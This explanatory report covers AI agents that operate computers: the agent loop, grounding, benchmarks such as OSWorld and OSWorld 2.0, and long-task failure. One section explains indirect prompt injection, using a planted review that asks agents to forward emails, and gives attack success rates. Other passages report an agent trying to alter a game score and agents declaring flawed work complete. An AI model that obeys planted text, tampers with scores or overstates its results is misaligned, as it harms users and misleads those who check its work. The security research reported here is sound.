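# AI Agents That Use Computers: What Acting Adds to a Language Model, How It Is Tested, and Whether It Leads to General AI

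## From a model that answers to a system that acts

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It looks at a computer or an online service, acts on it, checks the result and repeats this until the task is done. A chat model answers in text and leaves the rest to the person. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) gives the example of an email from a coworker. A chatbot helps draft the reply, whereas an agent can in theory receive the email, work out a reply and send it. Agents that operate ordinary software, either through the screen, mouse and keyboard or through typed commands, are called computer-use agents.

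Companies began selling such agents to consumers in 2025, and in 2026 millions of people set one up. Some researchers see systems that act as the main route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. Others expect most of the progress to come from stronger models and see the ability to act as a fairly simple addition. To judge between these views, it helps to know what acting adds to a language model, starting with how little the model does by itself.

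### What the model outputs

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and, in many current models, pieces of images) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and feeds the longer sequence back in. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a paragraph. The model in an agent works the same way, however elaborate the system around it.

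Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. At that stage it continues text rather than answering questions, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper does. Developers then train it further on example conversations, with special markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and reward the replies that human graders (or other models standing in for them) prefer. The resulting model reads a message, writes a reply and then writes an end marker, at which point the program stops generating tokens and the person can respond. A chat model is a language model that produces a text reply to a message and has no effect on anything outside the conversation.

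To turn a language model into an agent, developers also teach it that it can write a tool call instead of a message. A tool call is a short structured output, such as the name of a calendar search tool followed by the word "dentist". It is only text, so a program around the model, called the harness, has to recognise it, run the search and add the result to what the model reads next. Whatever the agent acts on is its environment, which may be a desktop, a website, a code repository or a simulation of one of these. An agent is therefore a language model in a loop in which it chooses actions, sees their results and decides when to stop.

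The same model, with the same parameters, can answer questions or act as an agent. Commercial products also combine the two, since a chatbot that searches the web before replying already runs a short loop of acting and reading the result. "Chat model" and "agent" are therefore best understood as two ways of using a model.

### The loop in symbols

Write s for the state of the environment: every appointment in a clinic's booking system, say, or every file on a disk. The agent rarely sees all of s. It gets an observation y, such as a screenshot or the output of a command. The history h contains the task and everything that has happened since:

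h = (task, y₀, a₁, y₁, a₂, y₂, …)

From h the model chooses an action a. The harness carries it out, and the environment moves to a new state:

s′ = T(s, a)

T stands for the rules that govern the environment, such as the website's code or the operating system. The harness then collects an observation y′ of the new state, adds a and y′ to the history and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model stops it or the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money. The trajectory of an attempt is the full record of its observations, reasoning, actions and results, in order.

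*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop, except that the model chooses its action from a running context c, the text currently in front of it. An update rule builds the next context from the old context, the action and the observation. This difference matters in practice because the history of a long task keeps growing, but the context window, the limited amount of text and images a model can take into account at once, does not. The update rule eventually has to leave something out.

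In this notation, a single chat reply is the loop cut off after one step, with one history, one output and no y′. Most of the reply's limits follow from this. It draws only on training data and what the person typed, so it has no information about which slots the clinic has free this afternoon. It changes nothing in the clinic's system, and if part of it is wrong, no error message comes back. The model stops when the text is complete, without having to decide whether the task is done.

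People who use chatbots for practical work fill these gaps themselves. They try the suggested fix, paste the error message into the chat, and try the next suggestion. The loop already exists here, but a person does the job of the harness.

Wang and colleagues connect the loop to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control and communication. Its basic feedback rule is u(t) = K(r(t) − y(t)), where r is the target, y is the measured output, K sets how strongly the controller responds, and u is the correction it applies. A thermostat does roughly this with temperature. A controller that ignores y is open-loop, and the effects of disturbances accumulate unless the system it controls is stable. A model that gives a single reply is open-loop in this sense, while an agent closes the loop by observing the results of its actions.

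The analogy is useful but limited. A thermostat can subtract one temperature from another, but an agent gets its feedback as text, such as a compiler error or a page of search results, and can't calculate a correction from it. The model has to read the result and change its plan, and it can fail to do so. Wang and colleagues use the term "feedback blindness" for this failure, in which the model repeats its earlier plan as if the tool had returned nothing. A harness is partly meant to make this less likely by intercepting tool calls, putting the results in order and returning them in a form that the next step has to deal with. The loop therefore gives a model the chance to correct itself, but how often it does so has to be measured.

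### One request, handled both ways

Suppose someone writes: "Move my dentist appointment from Tuesday to Thursday afternoon."

A chat model with no tools can draft a polite message to the clinic, write a script for a phone call, explain how online booking systems usually handle changes, or ask which clinic it is. It can just as easily write "I've moved your appointment to Thursday", which would be false. In every case, the appointment stays on Tuesday until the person acts.

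Now give the same model access to the person's calendar and a web browser. One plausible trajectory looks like this:

| Turn | Action (a) | Observation that comes back (y′) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the calendar for "dentist" | One entry: Tuesday, 10:30, with the clinic's name |
| 2 | Read Thursday's calendar from noon onwards | A meeting from 12:30 to 15:00, then nothing |
| 3 | Open the clinic's page for changing a booking | Free on Thursday: 13:00, 15:30 and 16:15 |
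| 4 | Choose 15:30 and confirm | Error: this time is no longer available |
| 5 | Reload the list of free times | Free on Thursday: 13:00 and 16:15 |
| 6 | Choose 16:15 and confirm | Confirmation: Thursday, 16:15 |
| 7 | Move the calendar entry to Thursday, 16:15 | The calendar shows the new time |
| 8 | Reopen the clinic's list of bookings | One appointment, Thursday at 16:15; none on Tuesday |
| 9 | Stop, and tell the person the new time | |

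An agent working through the screen would need several clicks for some of these rows, but the logic would be the same.

The agent made no mistake at turn 3, because the 15:30 slot was free then, but another patient had taken it by turn 4. The state of a real environment can change for reasons unrelated to the agent, so T also has to cover what other people do, and an observation can be out of date one turn later. A chat model given the same list of times would also have recommended 15:30, but it would never have learned that the slot was taken. A feedback-blind agent would have kept pressing "confirm" on 15:30.

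The agent also has to judge when to stop. If it had stopped after turn 6, the clinic's records would have been right but the person's own calendar would have been wrong. Turn 8 only checks that the old booking has gone before the agent reports success. The agent also has to judge when to ask permission. The person asked for "Thursday afternoon", so taking 16:15 without asking seems fine. If the person had asked for 15:30 exactly, it would have been better to check with them at turn 5.

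### What people call "agentic"

The word "agentic" covers at least three arrangements, and claims about one often get carried over to another.

The simplest agent is a single model in a loop with some tools. A coding agent that edits files and runs tests fits this description and may never look at a screen. A research assistant that only searches and reads also fits it.

A computer-use agent has the same loop, with ordinary software as its environment. *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) describes one built by the company H that works from screenshots alone. At each turn, its model writes down anything worth keeping from the current screen, its reasoning about what to do next, and an action. If the action is to click on "the blue submit button", a specialised model converts that description into screen coordinates. The system then performs the click and takes a new screenshot.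 When the model proposes a final answer, a separate module checks it using the task, the record of actions and the latest screenshots, then either ends the run or returns comments to the model so it can continue.

A team of agents consists of several loops that divide up the work, often with one model planning and handing out subtasks. Surfer 2 works this way on complicated tasks, when it switches on a planning module that breaks the job into goals the system can check and hands them to the model that does the clicking. It skips the planner on simple tasks, so the same product can count as one agent or several depending on the task.

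All of these can be more or less autonomous. Feng and Chen (2026), in *How Smart Is Your GUI Agent?*, propose six levels for agents that work through graphical interfaces, modeled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 0, the user opens the calendar, types in an event and clicks "Save". At level 1, the software only makes suggestions, such as pointing out that an email mentions an attachment but has none. A level 2 agent carries out single commands like "Open Instagram". At level 3, the user asks for an alarm at 7:30 every weekday, and the agent finds the clock application, checks whether the alarm already exists and creates it if not. It waits for confirmation if something unexpected comes up, such as a request for new permissions. A level 4 agent takes the latest sales data from one program, makes a chart in another and emails it to the boss, interrupting the user only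 for something like a login. A level 5 agent can carry out a request like "I'm onboarding a new employee, please handle everything" on any software.

Feng and Chen place most agents in practical use between levels 1 and 3, and treat products such as Anthropic's Claude Computer Use as a step towards level 4. That judgement is based on products from 2025 or earlier, so it is better read as a baseline than as a description of late 2026. The scale also combines how hard a task the agent can manage with how much its user allows it to do without asking, although the two can vary independently. If a user requires an agent capable of level 4 work to get approval for every purchase, the agent becomes less autonomous but remains just as capable.

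### From WebGPT to personal agents

The loop predates the commercial products. In December 2021 OpenAI published WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-only browser, with commands to search, follow links, scroll and save quotations. ReAct, a method that researchers at Princeton and Google published in October 2022, had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions such as looking up a Wikipedia page, so that each result could inform its next thought. Three years later, Andreux and colleagues still describe the acting part of Surfer 2 as a ReAct loop. Auto-GPT, an open-source program from March 2023, wrapped GPT-4 in a loop that set its own subtasks from a goal the user typed in. It drew huge attention but often got stuck repeating steps, an early sign that a loop alone does not make a reliable agent. In October 2024 Anthropic released computer use as a public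 test feature, which let its Claude model operate a desktop from screenshots with mouse and keyboard. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent with its own web browser. The Information's *OpenAI Develops Features to Counter Grok Bot, Mulls Response to Meta's Muse* credits OpenAI with pioneering AI that takes over browsers and other applications. WebGPT gives that claim some support, but Anthropic's release came first for general control of a desktop.

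Personal agents, assistants that keep working between conversations, arrived in 2026. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, at first for adults in the United States. *Introducing Muse* describes an agent that "doesn't just answer questions". It runs on a dedicated secure computer with its own browser and works across the apps a person uses every day. On 21 October Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set one up. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, adds that a quarter of them used it daily, most commonly for shopping, with an average purchase of over $200.

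Setting up an agent is a weaker sign of interest than using one. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that, some weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people prompted Muse at least once a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. Roughly a million people a week were therefore using it without prompting it, which would be strange for a chatbot but makes sense for an agent that works on standing tasks.

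OpenAI's answer, Dots, came out on 29 September 2026 for Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers. Fried (2026) reports in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* that each dot has its own cloud computer. The user gives it a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone, and the dot works in the background and contacts the user when it needs a decision. People with personal accounts at first needed ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

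With Operator, a person started every task. The dot in the television example finds the task itself and needs the person only for permission, so the agent now partly decides when to begin, as well as when to stop.

These products still have to work with software designed for people. Meta is developing a standard with partners including Shopify and Walmart that would let a customer's agent deal directly with a shop's agent. Its finance chief, Susan Li, told analysts in October that she expects the market to move away from agents "attempting to navigate every digital experience like a human", as Osmonbekov reports. She also expects uneven adoption, since many businesses are wary of giving up their direct relationship with customers. Until those businesses accept such a standard, an agent changing a booking will often have to find and press the same button a person would.

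## How an agent sees a screen and operates software

To press the "Confirm" button on a clinic's website, an agent must get a representation of the page, decide what to press, identify the button by name or position, and issue an action that the harness can carry out. Then it has to look at the page again to see the result, because a click returns no message. Any of these steps can go wrong, and it matters a good deal whether the agent uses a mouse or typed commands.

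### What comes in

The most general observation an agent can receive is a screenshot. The harness captures the display, often at 1920 by 1080 pixels, and the model reads the image with the task text. The image shows whatever a person would see, including a greyed-out button or a pop-up that covers half the page. It leaves out anything a person would have to scroll to, and the model can misread small print.

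An accessibility tree gives an agent the exact text of an interface, so the agent doesn't have to read it from a screenshot. The tree is a structured list of interface elements that operating systems and browsers maintain mainly for screen readers, which read interfaces aloud to blind people. An entry might give an element's role (button), its name ("Confirm"), its state (enabled) and its position. The list depends on labels written by the software's developers, so an icon without a label may appear only as "button".

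On the web, an agent can also read the page source, the code the browser builds the page from. The source often holds more than the screen shows, such as menu items that appear only after a click. But it can be very long, and for some software it is nearly useless. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) points out that Office for the web draws much of its interface on a canvas, which the browser treats as a picture, so an agent can't get a spreadsheet's cells from the source.

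### Finding the button

Grounding means matching an intention, such as "press Confirm", to the right place or element on the screen. With an accessibility tree, the model can name the element and leave the harness to look up its position. With only a screenshot, the model has to output the position as coordinates.

Some harnesses have the model use a grid that runs from 0 to 1000 in each direction, whatever the size of the screen. LLM Reference's *OSWorld-Verified*, a web page that tracks test scores and settings, lists this arrangement for Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1. If the model outputs the grid position (u, v) on a 1920 by 1080 screen, the harness clicks at

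x = 1920 × u/1000, y = 1080 × v/1000

so (620, 710) becomes a click at about pixel (1190, 767). A button 80 pixels wide and 30 high covers roughly 42 by 28 units of this grid. If the model aims for the middle and is 15 units too low, it misses. A click on empty space does nothing, but a click on the "Cancel" button just below could lose the booking.

Some systems, such as Surfer 2, use a separate model to locate things on the screen. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that did most to define the field, describes this arrangement as common. The best general models can now both plan and locate things on the screen.

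### What goes out and what comes back

Epoch AI's *OSWorld*, a short guide to the benchmark, lists a few basic screen actions: clicking, typing, scrolling, dragging and waiting. An agent with a command line can instead write a text command to move a file or run a program. An agent with access to an API, an interface that one program offers to another, can send a structured request directly to a service without opening a web page. The model writes all of these actions as tool calls.

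Screens and command lines differ much more in their feedback than in the actions they allow. After a click, the agent gets another screenshot and has to work out what changed. If the harness takes the screenshot before the page updates, the agent may click "Confirm" a second time. A command returns text and an exit code, a number that is zero if the command ran without error. Wang and colleagues consider screen feedback richer but command-line feedback cleaner, since the exit code marks success or failure explicitly. But the exit code only shows whether the command itself succeeded, so it is still zero if the agent moves the wrong file.

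| | Screen, mouse and keyboard | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | A picture of everything visible, from which the agent has to infer success | Exact text and an exit code, but nothing about programs the agent did not ask about |
| Reach | Almost any software a person can operate, if the agent can also drag, right-click and scroll | Files, scripts and programs that accept commands |
| Speed | Many small steps, often with a new screenshot after each | One command can replace a long series of clicks |
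| Reversibility | Often an "undo" function, a wastebasket or a confirmation box | Deletion can be immediate and final |

Actions that can't be undone call for the most caution. Wang and colleagues point to commands that wipe a folder or a database table immediately, without confirmation. Warnings are more common on a screen, but they help only if the agent notices them, and Wang and colleagues describe agents that treat "Confirm Delete" just like "Next". Some actions are equally hard to reverse either way, such as sending an email with a click or a script.

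### Agents that use both

Existing models can do worse when they are given tools as well as the screen. An agent with both could change a whole spreadsheet column with one tool call, then check the result on the screen. *ToolCUA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested existing models on a version of OSWorld that adds more than 150 tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 61.9% to 48.4%, and that of EvoCUA-32B, a model trained specifically for computer use, fell from 52.6% to 40.5%. A small Qwen model barely changed, mainly because it almost never called a tool.

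These models had learned about clicking and about tools largely from separate examples, so they had little practice at choosing between them. To provide it, Hu and colleagues took recordings of successful work on the screen, had a model invent tools that could replace stretches of clicking, and mixed the two kinds of action in new training examples. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that earns rewards more likely. The reward for an attempt was

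R = R_format + R_accuracy + 0.4 R_tool + 0.2 R_length

The first two terms reward valid output and a finished task. The others count only if the attempt succeeds. R_tool is 1 if the agent used tools on a task labelled as suited to them, or did not use them on a task labelled as unsuited, and 0 otherwise. R_length compares the number of steps with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. If the average is 20 steps, a success in 15 scores 1 + 5/20 = 1.25, and a success in more than 20 scores less than 1. The trained model, which has 8 billion parameters, solved 42.9% of tasks using only the screen and 46.8% with tools, while its average number of steps fell from 19.4 to 14.9.

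Someone has to build such tools for each application. *HybridCUA* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the command line instead, because it comes with the operating system. At each step, the agent receives the current screenshot and the output of the last command, which is empty if the last action was a click. Before training, access to the command line lowered the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on OSWorld from 38.8% to 18.4%. After training, the model with both interfaces reached 53.6% in an average of 14.0 steps. A version with matching training but only the screen reached 50.4% in 22.1 steps, so adding the command line reduced the number of steps more than it raised accuracy.

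Chen and colleagues ran each training task 16 times with the screen only, 16 times with commands only and 16 times with both, then compared success rates to decide which tasks suited the command line. They also penalised individual commands that failed. Removing that penalty hardly changed accuracy, but the share of commands that produced errors ended at 16.5% instead of 11.5%. Choosing the right interface and using it reliably seem to be partly separate skills.

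Most of these are small models, and the Claude model dates from 2025, so the losses are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026. But they show that an extra tool can make an agent worse until the model learns when to use it.

Batching also saves steps. The model sends several actions in one tool call, such as clicking a cell, typing 200 and pressing Enter, and the harness carries them out in order. Chen and colleagues' agent can put several mouse and keyboard actions in one short script, and Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists batched tools as a separate test setting. The agent makes fewer calls to the model but doesn't check the screen between actions. In the dentist example, a batch of "choose 15:30, confirm, move the calendar entry" would have left the calendar showing an appointment the clinic never made. Batching therefore suits filling in a row of spreadsheet cells better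 than using a page where other people are also booking.

### Short tasks, from 12% to about 90%

The OSWorld benchmark has 369 tasks in real operating systems and ordinary software. Steel.dev's *OSWorld*, which tracks published results, quotes some of the requests, such as turning on Chrome's "Do Not Track" feature and reopening the last closed tab. Each task starts from a prepared state, and a script checks the computer's state after the agent finishes. When Xie and colleagues published the benchmark in April 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model completed 12%. The models struggled mainly with grounding and knowing how the software worked.

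Faults in the test caused some of the failures. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how a team of about ten people spent roughly two months on some 300 reported problems. Some websites had blocked agents as robots or removed a button that a task required. One task asked for a green background without specifying the shade. In another, the set-up script pressed the down arrow eight times to place the cursor in a document, which worked only if the document had already opened. The team mostly changed the scripts that check the results, and left the tasks unchanged where it could.

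Scores rose quickly on the corrected version. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* reproduces the official results up to August 2026, and the table below adds the original 2024 result.

| Date of result | Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 (original tasks) | Best model in the first study | 12.2% |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1, a framework that also writes code | 60.8% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, screen only | 62.9% |
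| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, screen only | 72.1% |
| July 2026 | Intelligence Indeed Agent, a framework that also writes code | 90.2% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, screen only | 86.0% |

Developers' own figures are similar. The highest that Steel.dev had recorded by October 2026 was 86.1%, for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max.

Better models explain much of this rise, but the number of steps an agent is allowed also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The comparison between 86% for agents and 72% for people is also inexact, because the human figure comes from the original tasks, before the corrections. Still, the scores show that short, everyday computer tasks are no longer a serious obstacle for the best agents. OSWorld 2.0 is a separate and much harder test. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about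 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*.

The kinds of failure that remain have also changed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Some of those verdicts were wrong, and among the genuine failures, poor planning and checking outweighed errors in grounding and carrying out actions. But *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), which graded agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals, still found click mistakes among the important failures. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

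### Office work from screenshots alone

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, set out to build a hard test of office work in the browser, but found in December 2026 that the best models already scored close to the maximum. Each of the test's 52 main tasks gives the model a short brief and some files to edit in Excel, Word or PowerPoint for the web. The model sees the document only through screenshots, with no accessibility tree, text from the file or direct access to the file.

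The agent has 17 tools: 15 operate the browser, one runs a batch of actions and one ends the task. Most tasks allow 120 turns, with 50 more if the model has to produce a second file, and every task has a two-hour limit. A deterministic program with no AI model then grades the saved files, not the agent's description of its work. It checks them item by item and gives partial credit.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% at maximum effort, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. Most of the lost points came from two tasks in which the model must follow a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Opus scored 100% and the other three scored at least 99.5%. Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder by removing shortcuts and by basing tasks on the kinds of work that agents had failed at, but neither approach produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use.

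The firm then took away the browser and let the models edit the same files directly with code. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher for a third to half of the cost. The cost per attempt fell from about $0.17 to $0.09 for Terra and from about $2.90 to $0.94 for Opus. On a separate set of 25 longer banking tasks, using code cut Terra's costs by about 80%.

Misreading the screen caused most of the lost points, accounting for between 48% and 100% of each model's losses across the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited. Five models, including Terra, Opus and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. If an agent reads a 3 as an 8 and types the 8 into the right cell, it has no grounding problem and will get no error message.

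That makes the agents' own reports important, but they were poor. The instructions told each model to finish once it believed the work was complete. In 349 (87%) of 400 finished attempts that had lost points, the agent reported the work as done without naming any limit. So when something is wrong, the user usually won't hear about it from the agent. The 87% applies only to imperfect attempts, not to all reports.

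Running the task again corrects only some errors. For the four models with published figures, between 29% and 54% of the losses fell on items that the model got wrong in every attempt. Taking the most common answer from several attempts would remove most random slips, but it would keep a misreading that the model repeats each time, and the agreement might even make that misreading look more trustworthy.

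It is reasonable to call the tasks in the study "solved", but they were fairly short and used three well-known programs that wait for the next click. Applying the word to all software would overstate the result.

### Whether agents avoid the interface

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (July 2026) argues that agents get their results largely by bypassing the screen. Steelman Labs is a startup developing a separate model for mouse and keyboard control, so it has a commercial interest in this being true, but its examples, which come from OSWorld 2.0, are worth taking seriously. When asked to book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's code, found the internal address that handles reservations and sent the booking there. Instead of using an image editor to combine two pictures, it wrote a Python script. When given a game to play, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to change the recorded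 score to 150.

Steelman Labs thinks the models take these detours because they can't use interfaces as people do, and that plain clicking would be cheaper and more reliable. However, agents in the office study scored 98% with no code tools and no access to the files, and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified without coding actions. These models are newer than those in Steelman Labs' examples, but their results make it hard to maintain that the best agents write code because they can't click.

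The claim about cost also looks weak, at least for office files, where using code was cheaper. It might still hold for the hotel example, where the agent first had to figure out the site's hidden request system, but Artificial Analysis did not test that case.

The objection still applies to software that, unlike a spreadsheet, may change while the model thinks, such as a game or a video editor. Steelman Labs cites WebGames, a benchmark of simple tasks that require an ordinary person's reaction time and motor control. People succeed more than 95% of the time, and models lag far behind. An agent that takes a screenshot, thinks for several seconds and then clicks is badly suited to moving targets, however good its grounding. The two line-following tasks in the office study also suggest that some visual skills remain weak.

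Bypassing the screen can be wrong even when it works. A booking page may show the cancellation terms just above the final button, and an agent that submits the reservation without opening the page could miss them. Changing the game score was more clearly wrong, because the task was to play the game.

### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

An agent that reads web pages also reads whatever other people have put there. Suppose someone leaves a review on the clinic's booking page saying that assistants must forward the patient's recent emails to a certain address before changing an appointment. A person would ignore it, but the model receives the review in the same sequence of tokens as the user's request. Markers label each part, and developers train models to treat text from a page as information, not orders, but this learned tendency can fail. Security researchers call the attack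 prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the instructions come through a page, file or email.

A chat model that follows an instruction planted in the review may give a bad answer, which the person can still reject, but an agent with access to the email account may send the messages. The agent may also read hundreds of pages, comments and search results that its user never looks at, so attackers have many more places to plant an instruction.

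How often the attack works depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a large public competition in which 3.13% of attempts against computer-use agents succeeded. Success rates ranged from 1.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, rebuilt published attacks as handwritten templates and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in the browser. None of 140 multi-step attacks worked. When the same models acted as coding agents, instructions planted in their skills succeeded up to 100% of the time. Saban concludes that developers have hardened their models mainly for the browser, which attackers target most.

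Even in the browser, that resistance weakens when an attacker can revise the planted instruction. In October, *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with a fixed instruction and then with an attacker that could revise it, for up to 64 attempts in all. The fixed instructions succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. With revision, the success rate rose to 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five.

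Some of that increase comes from having more tries. For GPT-5.5, which started at 0.49%, 64 independent tries at the same rate would succeed on about 27% of tasks (1 − (1 − 0.0049)⁶⁴). The actual figure was 65%, so the revisions made a large difference. An attacker doesn't need 64 chances at one victim, because anyone with access to the same agent can test attacks privately and publish only the version that works.

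The agents resisted harmful actions better than harmful answers. Sonnet 5 gave the attacker's answer on 40.57% of the tasks where that was the goal, but made the attacker's change to an application on only 7.90% of the tasks where that was the goal. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 81.43% and 28.52%. Newer models may do better. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection. Still, an 8% failure rate under a determined attack is high for software that can spend money. A harness can reduce the damage by asking the user before each payment or outgoing email, although the user then has to read the requests.

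## Why long tasks fail: errors, hidden information and checking

The best agents get almost every short office task right, yet they still leave most jobs of an hour or two unfinished. Part of the explanation is multiplication. If a task has n steps and each one succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete the eight actions in the dentist example about 92% of the time. Over 300 steps it would succeed only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

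Agents can also notice mistakes and put them right. Suppose the agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do any harm. A step then goes wrong only if the agent makes an error and fails to repair it:

P = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time (p = 0.99) and repairs 90% of its errors (r = 0.9), its effective success rate is 99.9% per step, and it completes a 300-step task about 74% of the time. Repairing nine errors in ten has the same effect here as making one-tenth as many errors. Either improvement raises the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time from about 69 steps to about 693.

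Real agents don't follow this formula closely, partly because their errors are not independent. In the office study, models lost many of their points on items they got wrong in every attempt. When errors cluster, an average success rate per step can be badly misleading. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 98% on the other half. Over 300 steps, it completes about 74% of the first group and almost none of the second, or 37% overall. With its average rate of 98.95%, the formula would give 4%. Retrying would also help very little with the second group.

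Some steps also matter far more than others. An agent can usually fix a missed click on a menu by clicking again, but a misread rule at the start can spoil all the work that depends on it, even if the agent carries out every later step perfectly. The repair rate varies too, since a click that opens the wrong window is easier to notice than a misread number. The formula shows why small differences in reliability and repair matter so much over hundreds of steps, but it can't predict how an agent will do on a particular job.

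### A test made of longer jobs

XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released OSWorld 2.0 on 26 June 2026 to test agents on long tasks. The lab's paper, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), reports a median of about 1.6 hours per task, compared with about two minutes for the original OSWorld. The 108 tasks include preparing purchase orders, filling in visa forms, editing video and rebuilding a machine part from an engineering drawing. Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 steps per task when it performed one action at a time.

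The lab built 31 websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, so it could control their contents and inspect them afterwards. It filled them with consistent records for each task's user. The request often leaves out a detail that the agent has to find in an old form or message. In ten tasks the situation changes while the agent works, for example when a new message arrives. Six tasks test whether the agent asks questions when it should. A language model with a fixed set of facts about the task plays the user and answers them.

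Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints, which test the final state of the computer and the websites, so the agent can reach that state in any way. Ordinary code does most of the scoring. A language model judges the rest, about 12% of the total, such as whether an email suits its context. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which the agent meets every checkpoint. Partial completion is the average share of checkpoints met, weighted by importance.

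### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one task, the user wants to claim the costs of attending NeurIPS 2025 (an AI conference) and giving a talk at Stanford. The receipts are in the user's inbox, the charges are in a bank account, and the reimbursement rules are in a document that is already open. The user tells the agent to get personal details from an earlier claim.

XLANG Lab traces one attempt through five applications. By step 9, the agent had reached the part of the rules that lists an account code for each kind of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare. It then went through the inbox, where it had to pick out the total of $2,353.99 from an Airbnb receipt that also listed four nights at $461.50, a service fee and taxes. At step 139, it opened the earlier claim to find the user's employee number and cost centre, which appeared nowhere else. At step 249, it filtered the bank account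 for travel and found the four charges to check against the receipts. It ran a script at step 274 to assemble three evidence documents, began the new form at about step 290, and submitted the claim at step 492.

The attempt scored 0.76. The agent got the location for a daily allowance wrong and left a few images out of the supporting documents. It had read the rules near the start and needed them again almost 300 steps later. XLANG Lab attributes part of the problem to the agent losing details as it moved between applications. Memory aids are meant to prevent this by storing such details outside the running context.

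Under binary completion, this attempt counts the same as one in which the agent never opened the inbox. The user could probably correct the claim in a few minutes, but would first have to know that something was wrong, and the agent had already submitted the claim. Partial completion better measures how much work the agent did, while binary completion is closer to how often someone could leave the job to it.

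### The results in June

XLANG Lab gave each agent up to 500 steps and only screenshots to look at. The best agent at launch finished about a fifth of the tasks.

| Agent, June 2026 | Binary completion | Partial completion | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched actions | 20.6% | 54.8% | about $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched actions | 18.2% | 48.9% | about $34 |
| GPT-5.5, batched actions | 13.0% | 49.5% | about $26 |
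| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single actions | 8.3% | 41.5% | about $22 |
| MiniMax M3, single actions | 4.6% | 22.3% | about $2 |

These partial scores are much higher than the binary ones, but the gap would be even larger if errors were independent. An agent that met each of 27 checkpoints independently 55% of the time would meet all of them about once in ten million attempts. Opus 4.8 met every checkpoint on one task in five, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks, as in the example of the agent with two kinds of work.

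Dividing the cost per task by the completion rate gives about $350 for each task that Opus 4.8 finished and about $200 for GPT-5.5. These figures leave out the cost of checking which tasks each agent finished.

Completion also fell with length, though not in the way the simple formula predicts.

| Time a skilled person needs | Number of tasks | GPT-5.5 completed | Claude Opus 4.7 completed |
|---|---|---|---|
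| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% |

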